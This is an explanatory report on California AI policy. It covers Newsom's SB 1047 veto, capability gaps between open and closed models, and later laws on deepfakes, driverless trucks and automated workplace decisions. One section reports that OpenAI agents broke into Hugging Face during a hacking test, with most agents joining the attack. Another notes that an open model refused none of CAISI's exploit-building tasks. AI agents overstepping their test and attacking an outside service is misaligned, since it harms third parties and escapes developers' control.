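The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its general ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but the gap to the strongest closed models depended heavily on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 93 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The scores were 42 and 80 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, and 21 and 57 on a test of building working attacks from known software flaws.

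Easy or familiar tests can therefore make the smaller model look closer to the larger one than it is. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores on private tests and could make the gap look larger than it is.

Models small enough to run on a home computer are also close behind the most capable ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be somewhat longer in real work.

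The best example supporting Newsom's claim so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* published the company's own figures, which put the model marginally ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0).

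SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. If that base resembles GLM-5, post-training would have needed more than 13 times as much computation as the main training run to bring the total to 10^26 operations. That is hard to imagine for a company that, according to CAISI, had $105 million in revenue in 2025.

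In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's hacking ability 6 to 7 months behind that of the best closed models. In an experiment described on the same page, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for a web browser to build working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the best can evidently still do serious harm.

### Which models caused the incidents of 2026

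The best-known AI incident of 2026 involved models from a leading developer, OpenAI. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a smaller open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

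This incident supports the view that lawmakers should look at the largest developers first. It also began during a developer's own test, so a law that applied only once a customer used a model for a high-risk purpose would have come too late. But the incident does not show that the 10^26 threshold was right. Epoch AI lists no computation figure for any of OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and without those figures nobody outside the company can say which of its recent models SB 1047 would have covered.

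Known incidents are probably also a skewed sample. A large company can see what its agents did and may have to explain it in public, whereas nobody monitors the copies of an open model that people run on their own machines. The lack of a known comparable incident involving a small model is therefore only weak evidence that small models are safe.

### How far Newsom's claim holds

Newsom compared small models with those "targeted by SB 1047", which the bill defined by a fixed computation threshold. Read that way, his comparison proved right about general ability fairly soon, as Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 show. Even a lower threshold would not have covered a model as cheap as GLM-5, because the bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million.

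The claim is much weaker as a comparison with the best models of the day. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that the recent lag does not predict whether future open models will repeat those jumps. At least in hacking, new dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in the best-funded developers' models. If those developers had to test and report, the state and people who defend computer networks would get some months' notice of what smaller models may soon be able to do. Newsom's letter does not consider this advantage of regulating the largest models.

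Danger also depends on how a developer releases its model. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban customers, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. An open model's safeguards may also be weak. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with ten attack-building tasks, the model refused none of them. An open model that is six months behind could well be more dangerous than a stronger closed one, and a rule based on size alone does not account for this.

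For specialised scientific models, Newsom's claim is still a reasonable but unconfirmed worry. The legislature later adopted a cautious version of his general point in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

### What the California Report recommends

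The experts Newsom enlisted on the day of the veto published their findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). One chapter compares four kinds of thresholds for deciding which developers a law should cover.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Spares small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models |
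| Cost | Training computation | Developers can estimate it before training | Predicts risk poorly and soon goes out of date |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Close to the danger itself | Known only after training, and experts must agree on the test |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Reflects how many people a failure could affect | Known only after release, and hard to count for open models |

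The report's general advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect startups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of the relevant abilities. The report then assesses each quantity by when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Without outside checks, companies may exempt themselves. The report cites an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them, after which few complied.

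Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on the developer, such as headcount. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have small workforces compared with large companies, and China's DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. A headcount rule might miss all of them and catch a big manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

They also write that lawmakers should not use training computation alone. Their reasons include better algorithms, distillation and the shift of computation from training to use. If lawmakers do use it, it may work best as a simple initial filter to decide which developers need a closer look, much as Heim and Koessler had proposed. They find tests of risk and measures of impact more promising but not yet ready, partly because experts disagree about which tests to trust. They consider monetary cost hard to compare between developers,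 which is a problem for SB 1047 because its definition also used cost.

The report says lawmakers should be able to replace whatever measure they choose, as well as adjust its threshold. It cites the EU's AI Act, which sets 10^25 operations as the default threshold. European regulators can also consider a model's test results or number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that falls below the threshold.

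SB 1047 partly followed this advice before the experts gave it. Developers had to assess any model that crossed the threshold, and the ban on release depended on the model's risk rather than its size. But the annual audits and the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model, even one that testing had shown to be harmless.

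## The AI bills Newsom signed and vetoed in September 2024

Newsom decided on most of the year's other AI bills in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. In the veto message, he wrote that he had signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days. Most of these deal with fake or AI-generated media, and few involve the high-risk environments, critical decisions or sensitive data that he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring. Two days before the SB 1047 veto, he also vetoed a bill on driverless trucks, which concerned a high-risk environment.

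### The bills he signed

The California governor's office gave the number of signed bills as 17 in its announcement on the day of the veto, but listed 18. Law360's *California Governor Signs 17 AI-Related Laws, Creates Task Force* (2024) used the lower number, and the law firm Foley's guide *Decoding California's Recent AI Laws* (2024) used the higher. The governor's office did not explain the difference. Someone may have counted AB 1831 and SB 1381 as one bill because their descriptions are identical, or the office may have written the total before adding SB 896, which Newsom signed the day of the announcement.

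All 18 bills concern either AI in general or generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The table sorts them by their main effect.

| Main effect | Bill | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts conduct | AB 1831, SB 1381 | Extend child pornography law to AI-generated material |
| Restricts conduct | SB 926 | Makes it a crime to create and distribute realistic fake sexual images that cause the person shown serious distress |
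| Restricts conduct | SB 981 | Makes social media platforms provide a way to report such images and have them removed |
| Restricts conduct | AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label deceptive election content |
| Restricts conduct | AB 2839 | Bans the distribution of deceptive election content |
| Restricts conduct | AB 2602 | Limits contracts that allow digital copies of a performer |
| Restricts conduct | AB 1836 | Bans most unauthorised digital copies of dead celebrities |
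| Restricts conduct | SB 1120 | Limits how health insurers use AI to decide on care |
| Requires disclosure | SB 942 | Makes developers mark AI-generated media and offer a detection tool |
| Requires disclosure | AB 2013 | Makes developers describe their training data |
| Requires disclosure | AB 2355 | Makes political committees disclose AI in their advertisements |
| Requires disclosure | AB 3030 | Makes health providers tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message |
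| Orders study or planning | SB 896 | Orders an analysis of AI threats to critical infrastructure |
| Orders study or planning | SB 1288 | Sets up a working group on AI in schools |
| Orders study or planning | AB 2876 | Has a state commission consider adding AI literacy to the curriculum |
| Defines terms | AB 1008 | Confirms that privacy law covers personal information stored in AI systems |
| Defines terms | AB 2885 | Gives state law one definition of AI |

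A few bills belong in more than one group. AB 2655 lets platforms label some content instead of removing it, and SB 896 also requires state agencies to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate with the public.

Only three of the 18 signed bills clearly meet one of the criteria in the veto message: SB 1120 and AB 3030, on health care, and AB 1008, on personal data. Newsom was only partly responsible for this. He vetoed AB 3048, another bill on personal data, but AB 2930, the main bill that year on automated decisions, never reached him. The package is still use-based regulation in a looser sense, since most of the bills target a particular harmful use, such as making a fake sexual image of someone.

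### Critical infrastructure and the workforce

In his veto message, Newsom listed workforce disruption and threats to critical infrastructure among the risks behind that year's proposals "to regulate AI companies", which overstates what he signed.

SB 896 is the only bill on the list about critical infrastructure. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats generative AI could pose to infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties, and to give the legislature a summary. It does not require utilities or AI developers to change anything. The office had already begun this work under an executive order Newsom issued in September 2023, and was studying energy systems with power companies and developers of frontier models. Newsom told it to look at water systems over the following year and communications after that.

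Ordering a study fits Newsom's demand for evidence, but it also means the one infrastructure bill he signed dealt with a potential risk rather than a "known" one. SB 1047 would have required developers to address much the same danger.

He also claimed that expert work on AI risks, such as the analyses under his executive order, had led lawmakers to introduce the dozen or so bills. The governor's office connects only SB 896 with that work. For the others, neither document gives any reason to think lawmakers were following an expert finding.

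The claim about the workforce has slightly more support, because AB 2602 gives performers and some other workers a say over digital copies of themselves. None of the 18 bills deals with layoffs, retraining or software that manages employees. The governor's office promised talks between academics, unions and businesses about AI at work, but no law required them. Newsom may also have been thinking of bills the legislature had sent him that he had not signed, such as AB 2286, on driverless trucks, which unions supported partly to protect drivers' jobs.

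### Digital copies of performers

AB 2602 covers contracts that let an employer use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of someone's voice or likeness. Such permission is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. An actor who signs away "all digital uses" without either could therefore still object when a studio generates a new scene with their face.

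AB 1836 requires prior consent, with some exceptions, to use a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, show or recording. Violators owe $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the National Law Review. These bills come closest to what Newsom says he wants from AI law because they address a harm that has already worried people in one industry, and they apply regardless of the size or cost of the model that made the copy.

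### Election deepfakes and the courts

On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed three bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in elections. The broadest, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive fakes of candidates, election officials or voting equipment. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after it. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label such content when someone reported it. AB 2355 requires only that political committees disclose when their advertisements contain AI-generated or substantially altered material.

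Conservative commentator Christopher Kohls sued over AB 2839 and AB 2655 the same day. In July he had posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Newsom had publicly denounced the video and cited it when he signed AB 2839, although a legislator had introduced the bill in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Federal judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction on 2 October. The law had taken effect when Newsom signed it, so it was in force for 15 days, and the state could not rely on it in the presidential election a month later.

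Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Mendez found that AB 2839 applied only to speech about elections, and only to certain kinds of false content. It also favored some viewpoints over others by punishing fakes likely to harm a candidate but not those likely to help. For example, a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe could break the law, but one of the same candidate rescuing a child could not. The law also gave candidates and broadcasters more lenient rules than everyone else.

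American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws like this, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but found that California could have done so while restricting less speech. He rejected the state's comparison with defamation and fraud because AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm and did not require that anyone had relied on the fake. He also found the law too vague.

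The law protected satire, as California had argued, but only if the satire carried a disclaimer. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the disclaimer would have been too large to fit on Kohls's videos. The institute represents Kohls, so its account is partisan, but it quotes the judge as agreeing that such a label would "kill the joke".

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, on 5 August 2025, in a case that Elon Musk's company X had joined. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute writes on the same page that the court did not address AB 2655. This must be a mistake or refer only to the later order, because in its own summary of the appeal the institute describes the challengers as defending a ruling that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites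 from liability for users' posts, overrides AB 2655. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their reply in March 2026.

So two of the best-known bills in the package never had much effect. When the harmful use is speech, a law aimed directly at it faces a constitutional test that most product safety rules do not. Newsom left this drawback out of the SB 1047 letter, though it does not make his preference for regulating uses wrong in general. Narrower disclosure duties, like those in AB 2355, have a better chance in court but do less to stop anyone determined to deceive.

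### Marking AI-generated media

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is meant to make fakes easier to recognise without banning them. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden information about a file's origin into the images, video and audio their systems produce, and let users add a visible label. They must also provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their systems.

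SB 942's user threshold is in tension with Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security. SB 942 doesn't cover an image generator with 50,000 users, and people who get used to labels may trust its unlabelled pictures more than they should. The objection is somewhat weaker here, since the number of users gives at least some indication of how many people will see a system's output. Still, Newsom signed SB 942, which leaves out small providers for similar practical reasons, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047.

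The original law was due to apply from January 2026, but in October 2025 Newsom signed AB 853, which moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must show users any available information about a file's origin. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of embedding such information in what they record. These duties help with a weakness in the original law, which allowed a social media site to strip out the mark a developer had put on an image. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* welcomed AB 853 as protection against scams.

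The new start date matched that of similar European Union rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, compared the hidden data to a list of ingredients.

Becker's SB 1000, from the 2026 session, would widen the law again. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the March version removed the user threshold, so smaller providers would have to comply. That version also dropped the duty to offer visible labels. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), gave fake pornography, scams and political disinformation as reasons to act. The law firm Wiley's September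 overview, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, still described SB 1000 as broadening the definition of a covered provider, and listed a second bill, AB 2713, that would revise the same law. Removing the threshold would answer the objection about small providers but impose new costs on startups.

### Training data

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, starting in January 2026. It has no size threshold and applies regardless of how customers use the system. Advocates of regulating only the uses of AI oppose such duties on development. Newsom signed the bill anyway, probably because publishing a summary costs far less than the audits and safety tests in SB 1047, and because nothing in AB 2013 can stop a company from releasing its model.

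Even this light duty led to a lawsuit from xAI, which asked a federal court to block the law. The court refused. By July 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit appeals court, where California argued that the law served an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### Driverless trucks

AB 2286, which Newsom vetoed, would have banned driverless vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more from operating without a human safety operator on board. The Assembly passed it 70 to 1, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*. The bill fit any preference Newsom had for narrow rules on dangerous uses. It did not mention computation or cost, and it covered software driving trucks on public highways, which almost certainly counts as a high-risk environment because a loaded truck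 in the United States can weigh 80,000 pounds.

He vetoed it on 27 September 2024, two days before he vetoed SB 1047. He had vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 316, a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported that the Teamsters union sponsored the earlier bill and highway safety advocates backed it, while technology companies and business groups opposed it.

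Newsom's reasons were mostly about who should make the rules. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called the first bill "unnecessary" because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been able to regulate driverless vehicles since 2012. The department could consult experts, update its rules as the technology changed and suspend a company's permit. He expected draft rules within months.

The DMV did not publish a draft on heavy vehicles until August 2024. Newsom (2024) relied on that draft in his second veto, *AB 2286 Veto Message*. The draft limited trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, excluded passengers and hazardous materials, and required companies to move to driverless operation in stages. He added that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them.

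When Newsom vetoed AB 2286, the DMV's rules already banned heavy driverless vehicles from the road. The veto left that ban in place and the DMV free to lift it later, whereas AB 2286 would have required the legislature to change the law before companies could run the vehicles without a human on board. The veto fits the remark in Newsom's SB 1047 letter that rules must keep pace with technology.

It fits less well with his insistence on evidence. He gave no crash figures or other safety data in either truck message, only the observation that other places allowed the tests. AB 2286 itself provided for a state report on the vehicles' performance and their effects on safety and jobs, according to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Keeping a human on board while the state collected that evidence would have been a cautious way to learn, and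 Newsom did not explain why he considered it worse.

Newsom wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments to AB 2286 before he vetoed it, but the bill's supporters did not accept them. Senator Wiener complained that he had received no such suggestions on SB 1047.

The final rules arrived on 28 April 2026, more than two and a half years after the first truck veto. They lift the ban on heavy autonomous vehicles but set strict conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 500,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open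 Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calls the framework more rigorous than the old one.

Large trucks in the United States are in fatal crashes only once or twice per 100 million miles, so a million miles of testing is too little to show whether the tested trucks kill fewer people than human drivers do. The tests can reveal common faults and near misses, but much depends on how strictly the DMV examines the safety case.

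### Other driverless-vehicle bills

Newsom also vetoed AB 3061 on 27 September. The bill would have required driverless-vehicle companies to report collisions and disengagements (when a vehicle leaves self-driving mode) and the DMV to publish the reports. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), Newsom supported the aim but called the July 2025 start date infeasible for the department and again referred to the draft rules. The 2026 rules do some of what the bill proposed. They expand collision reports and require data on miles travelled and on vehicles that get stuck.

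Newsom signed AB 1777, which covers driverless vehicles that break traffic laws or get in the way of an emergency response. Police had no driver to ticket, so the law lets them send the company a notice of noncompliance. Emergency officials can also order companies to keep their vehicles out of an area, and under the 2026 rules a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

AB 1777 regulates a high-risk setting, so Newsom's signing it is some evidence that he followed his stated principle. But the bill lets companies keep running their vehicles and adds duties for when something goes wrong, while AB 2286 would have removed the main commercial reason to build a driverless truck. Newsom signed the bill that cost the industry less and vetoed the other.

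Newsom went further on 30 September 2026, when he signed SB 1246, which allows local penalties when a driverless car blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes, as reported in Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Companies must also use US-based remote drivers with US licences and provide technicians who can reach a stranded car. Before then, several Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of San Francisco streets during a December 2025 power cut, and federal regulators had found a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says that amendments seem to have met some of the industry's concerns. Most of the duties do not begin until July 2028.

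## Automated decisions about workers and consumers

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system involved "critical decision-making". Bills on automated decision systems therefore test his reasoning more directly than bills on deepfakes or driverless trucks. These systems produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, which an employer, landlord or bank uses to make or shape a decision.

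The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, collects examples of automated decision systems going wrong. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from another hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. AI cameras in one company's delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost a bonus as a result.

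### The general bills, AB 2930 and AB 1018

The main 2024 bill on the subject was AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have required the developers and users of automated decision systems to assess them for discrimination. Users would also have had to tell people before using a system to help make an important decision about them. The bill originally covered areas such as employment, housing and credit, but late amendments limited it to employment. The Senate had not held a final vote on it when the session ended on 31 August 2024, four weeks before Newsom wrote his SB 1047 letter.

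Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2025 with AB 1018, which returned to the broader scope. It covered apartment leases, school admissions, hiring, promotion and dismissal, according to CalMatters, and applied to government agencies as well as businesses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as a large service workers' union and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group. In the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), a local board member of the union argued that California already forbids people to discriminate in such decisions and should hold automated systems to the same standard.

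The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025. In September, hours before the session ended, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026 to allow more talks with Newsom and over 70 opponents. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to technology companies' concerns. Senator Wiener, the author of SB 1047, formally requested that the bill be set aside, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. He had voted for it in committee, so he probably made the request as a courtesy to Bauer-Kahan.

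The bill came back on 21 August 2026 in a much weaker form. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), by the Orange County Business Council, describes the changes. Developers no longer had to assess a system's effects or submit to an independent audit, and mainly had to give their customers instructions and technical information. Several duties towards the people affected now applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejected rental application, and the deadline for some notices went from five days to 30.

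The last version of AB 1018, dated 28 August and reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), would have let businesses give advance notice through a general statement on their websites. People could still have appealed adverse decisions. OCBC acknowledged the bill was more targeted but still opposed it because it would have added another set of state rules and exposed businesses to lawsuits.

FastDemocracy's record of AB 1018 ends on 30 August, when the bill still needed a final Senate vote. The legislature had to pass ordinary bills by the next day. The National Law Review (2026) counts 25 major AI and privacy bills that reached Newsom, and AB 1018 is not among them. It almost certainly died without a vote, as AB 2930 had. The talks in 2025 suggest that Newsom had reservations about AB 1018, but it is unclear whether the concessions of August 2026 would have satisfied him.

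### What SB 7 would have required

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, dealt only with work, and it did reach Newsom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) protected both employees and independent contractors and applied to private and public employers of any size.

Employers would have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using a system to make decisions about pay, schedules, tasks, promotion and similar matters. The notice had to explain which decisions the system might affect, what data it used, who made it and any work quotas it set. Employers would also have had to keep a list of their systems and tell job applicants if software would help decide whether to hire them.

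The bill was stricter about discipline, dismissal and deactivation (cutting off a worker's access to an app that supplies their work). An employer could not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relied primarily on software, a human had to review the output and any other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer then had to tell the worker that it had used software, and the worker could request a copy of their own data from the past 12 months. Earlier versions gave workers a right to appeal, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

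Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal. Under SB 7, the packer would already have known about the system and its quota, and a manager would have had to review the output and any other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The manager could still have dismissed the packer. The packer could have asked a named person for more information but could not have made the company reconsider.

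### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he accepted that employers' unregulated use of automated decision systems can harm workers. But he wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He had complained in similar words that SB 1047 applied strict standards to basic functions.

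The complaint is partly fair. Some hotels use software that reorders housekeepers' tasks as guests check in, and SB 7 would have required those hotels to give housekeepers formal notice 30 days in advance. But the bill's definition excluded spam filters, calculators and databases, and a notice costs much less than an audit or an impact assessment.

He also objected to a clause that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for automated decisions about workers. He wrote that ratings can help employers reward people who do well, and that lawmakers should address the specific situations in which employers use them unfairly. His message describes the clause as a ban on "this practice altogether", which is accurate for ratings as the main input, but employers could still have given ratings a smaller role alongside other data, such as sales and attendance.

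On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 11, which would have required tools for making digital replicas to link to a warning about legal liability. He doubted that a warning would stop people from impersonating others. SB 7's notices would have informed the people a system might harm rather than those who might misuse it, but Newsom did not consider that difference in either veto message.

Newsom's veto of SB 7 is in tension with his SB 1047 letter. In 2024 he wanted lawmakers to focus on how people used AI, and SB 7 was entirely about one use. In vetoing it, he asked for a law aimed at particular ways employers misuse these systems. This position is coherent but much narrower than the 2024 letter suggested, and few broad laws on critical decisions could satisfy it.

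### The privacy agency's rules

Finally, Newsom cited forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. That law also protects workers' data and requires the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. Newsom wrote that the forthcoming rules would partly cover discipline and dismissal, and that the state should assess how well they worked before passing a new law.

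Newsom had pressed the agency to narrow those rules. Early drafts covered both software that played a key part in a human's decision and advertising based on people's behaviour. In April 2025 he wrote to the agency's board that the draft could have unintended consequences and impose costs large enough to threaten California's lead in technology. The board had told its staff to narrow the draft earlier that month, so his letter probably reinforced a change that was already under way.

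The final rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about work, housing, education, lending or health care. They leave out behavioural advertising. A business that uses software this way must give notice beforehand, explain a decision on request and let people opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out in some cases, such as when people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business can avoid all these duties if someone who understands the software's output considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

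The rules require notice before use, the kind of duty Newsom disliked in SB 7, but for far fewer systems. They also cover only businesses that the privacy law regulates, which leaves out government employers and most small firms.

The state had approved the privacy rules by the time of the veto. They were one of two sets of AI regulations that California finalised in 2025, according to the National Law Review (2025). The other set, from the state's civil rights regulators, applies discrimination law to automated hiring and similar tools. Newsom could still reasonably call the privacy rules forthcoming, because businesses already using automated decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Following his advice would have meant waiting until well into 2027 for the first results. Businesses do not have to send the agency summaries of their risk assessments until April 2028 (National Law Review,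 2025).

### From SB 7 to SB 947

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14, the Senate gave it final approval 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The table compares the final texts of SB 7 and SB 947, using GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) for the new law. The last column shows whether Newsom had specifically objected to each part of SB 7.

| Subject | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) | Objection in the veto? |
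|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees | No |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before first use | None | Yes |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | None | Yes, as part of the notices |
| List of systems in use | Required | None | No |
| Customer ratings | Not the only or main input | No limit | Yes |
| Workers who exercise legal rights | No use of software to identify, profile, predict or punish them | No use of software to predict and punish them | No |
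| Decisions based solely on software | Banned for discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Banned for discipline and dismissal | No |
| Human role when software is the main basis | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, or not use the output | No |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the past 12 months | Description of the data | No |
| Notice after the decision | Software's role and a human contact | The same, and that a human corroborated the output | No |
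| Burden of proof | No special rule | Employer must show compliance once someone shows that it used a system | No |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation | No |
| Start | January 2026 | July 2027 | No |

SB 947 drops everything Newsom had specifically criticised. Employers do not have to announce their systems in advance, and they can base automated decisions mainly on customer ratings. The new law concentrates on dismissal and discipline, where software mistakes do the most damage. This is close to the focused law Newsom had said he wanted.

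It does not answer Newsom's argument about waiting. When he signed SB 947, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would not apply to businesses already using them for another three months, so nobody could have assessed those rules in practice. SB 947's later start date helps a little, because employers will have had six months under the agency's rules before it applies. But the legislature would have to act very quickly to use anything it learned in that time. Newsom either changed his mind about needing the evidence or had never considered it essential.

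The law is also narrower in ways that Newsom had not asked for. The most important is probably that it excludes independent contractors. California treats most drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft as contractors, and a standard example of a robot boss is an algorithm that closes a driver's app account, known as deactivation. The version that the Assembly committee considered in June 2026 still covered contractors. Uber and Lyft both opposed it, and the final law covers only employees. The legislature therefore removed protection against deactivation, which Newsom had expressed concern about in his veto message. The word "deactivation" remains in one enforcement clause, apparently by oversight.

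A smaller change of wording could matter to unions. SB 7 would have barred employers from using a system to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. SB 947 says "predict and take adverse action". Read literally, that wording lets an employer use software to predict which workers will support a union, as long as it does not act against them on that basis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one such product, a company's Union Vulnerability Index, which flags groups of workers or locations that are likely to organise. Newsom had complained generally about overly broad restrictions and gave ratings only as an example, so he may also have had clauses like SB 7's in mind.

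### How much the human check is worth

SB 947 is stricter than the vetoed SB 7 in one respect. SB 7 would have allowed a manager to review a doubtful recommendation, find nothing to support it and act on it anyway. Under SB 947, an employer may not use a system's output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

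The June version would have required an independent investigation, but the final law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. The protection this gives depends on the data. In the delivery van case, a reviewer who watched the original video could have seen that another car had cut in. A reviewer who sees only a list of recorded violations may repeat the software's mistake. The law also sets no minimum time for a review and no training requirements for the reviewer, so a busy manager might approve dozens of dismissals in an afternoon.

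The corroboration and notice duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on software, a term the law does not define. An employer might claim that its managers made the decision and merely glanced at a score. But once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Workers will often struggle to show that a system was used, since the law no longer requires employers to disclose their systems in advance.

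The fine is low for a large company. If an employer dismissed 100 people without a human check and the state counted each dismissal as one violation, the fines would come to $50,000. Courts can also award damages, including punitive damages, and order an employer to stop violating the law. Public prosecutors enforce the law, as does the Labor Commissioner, a state official who handles workplace complaints.

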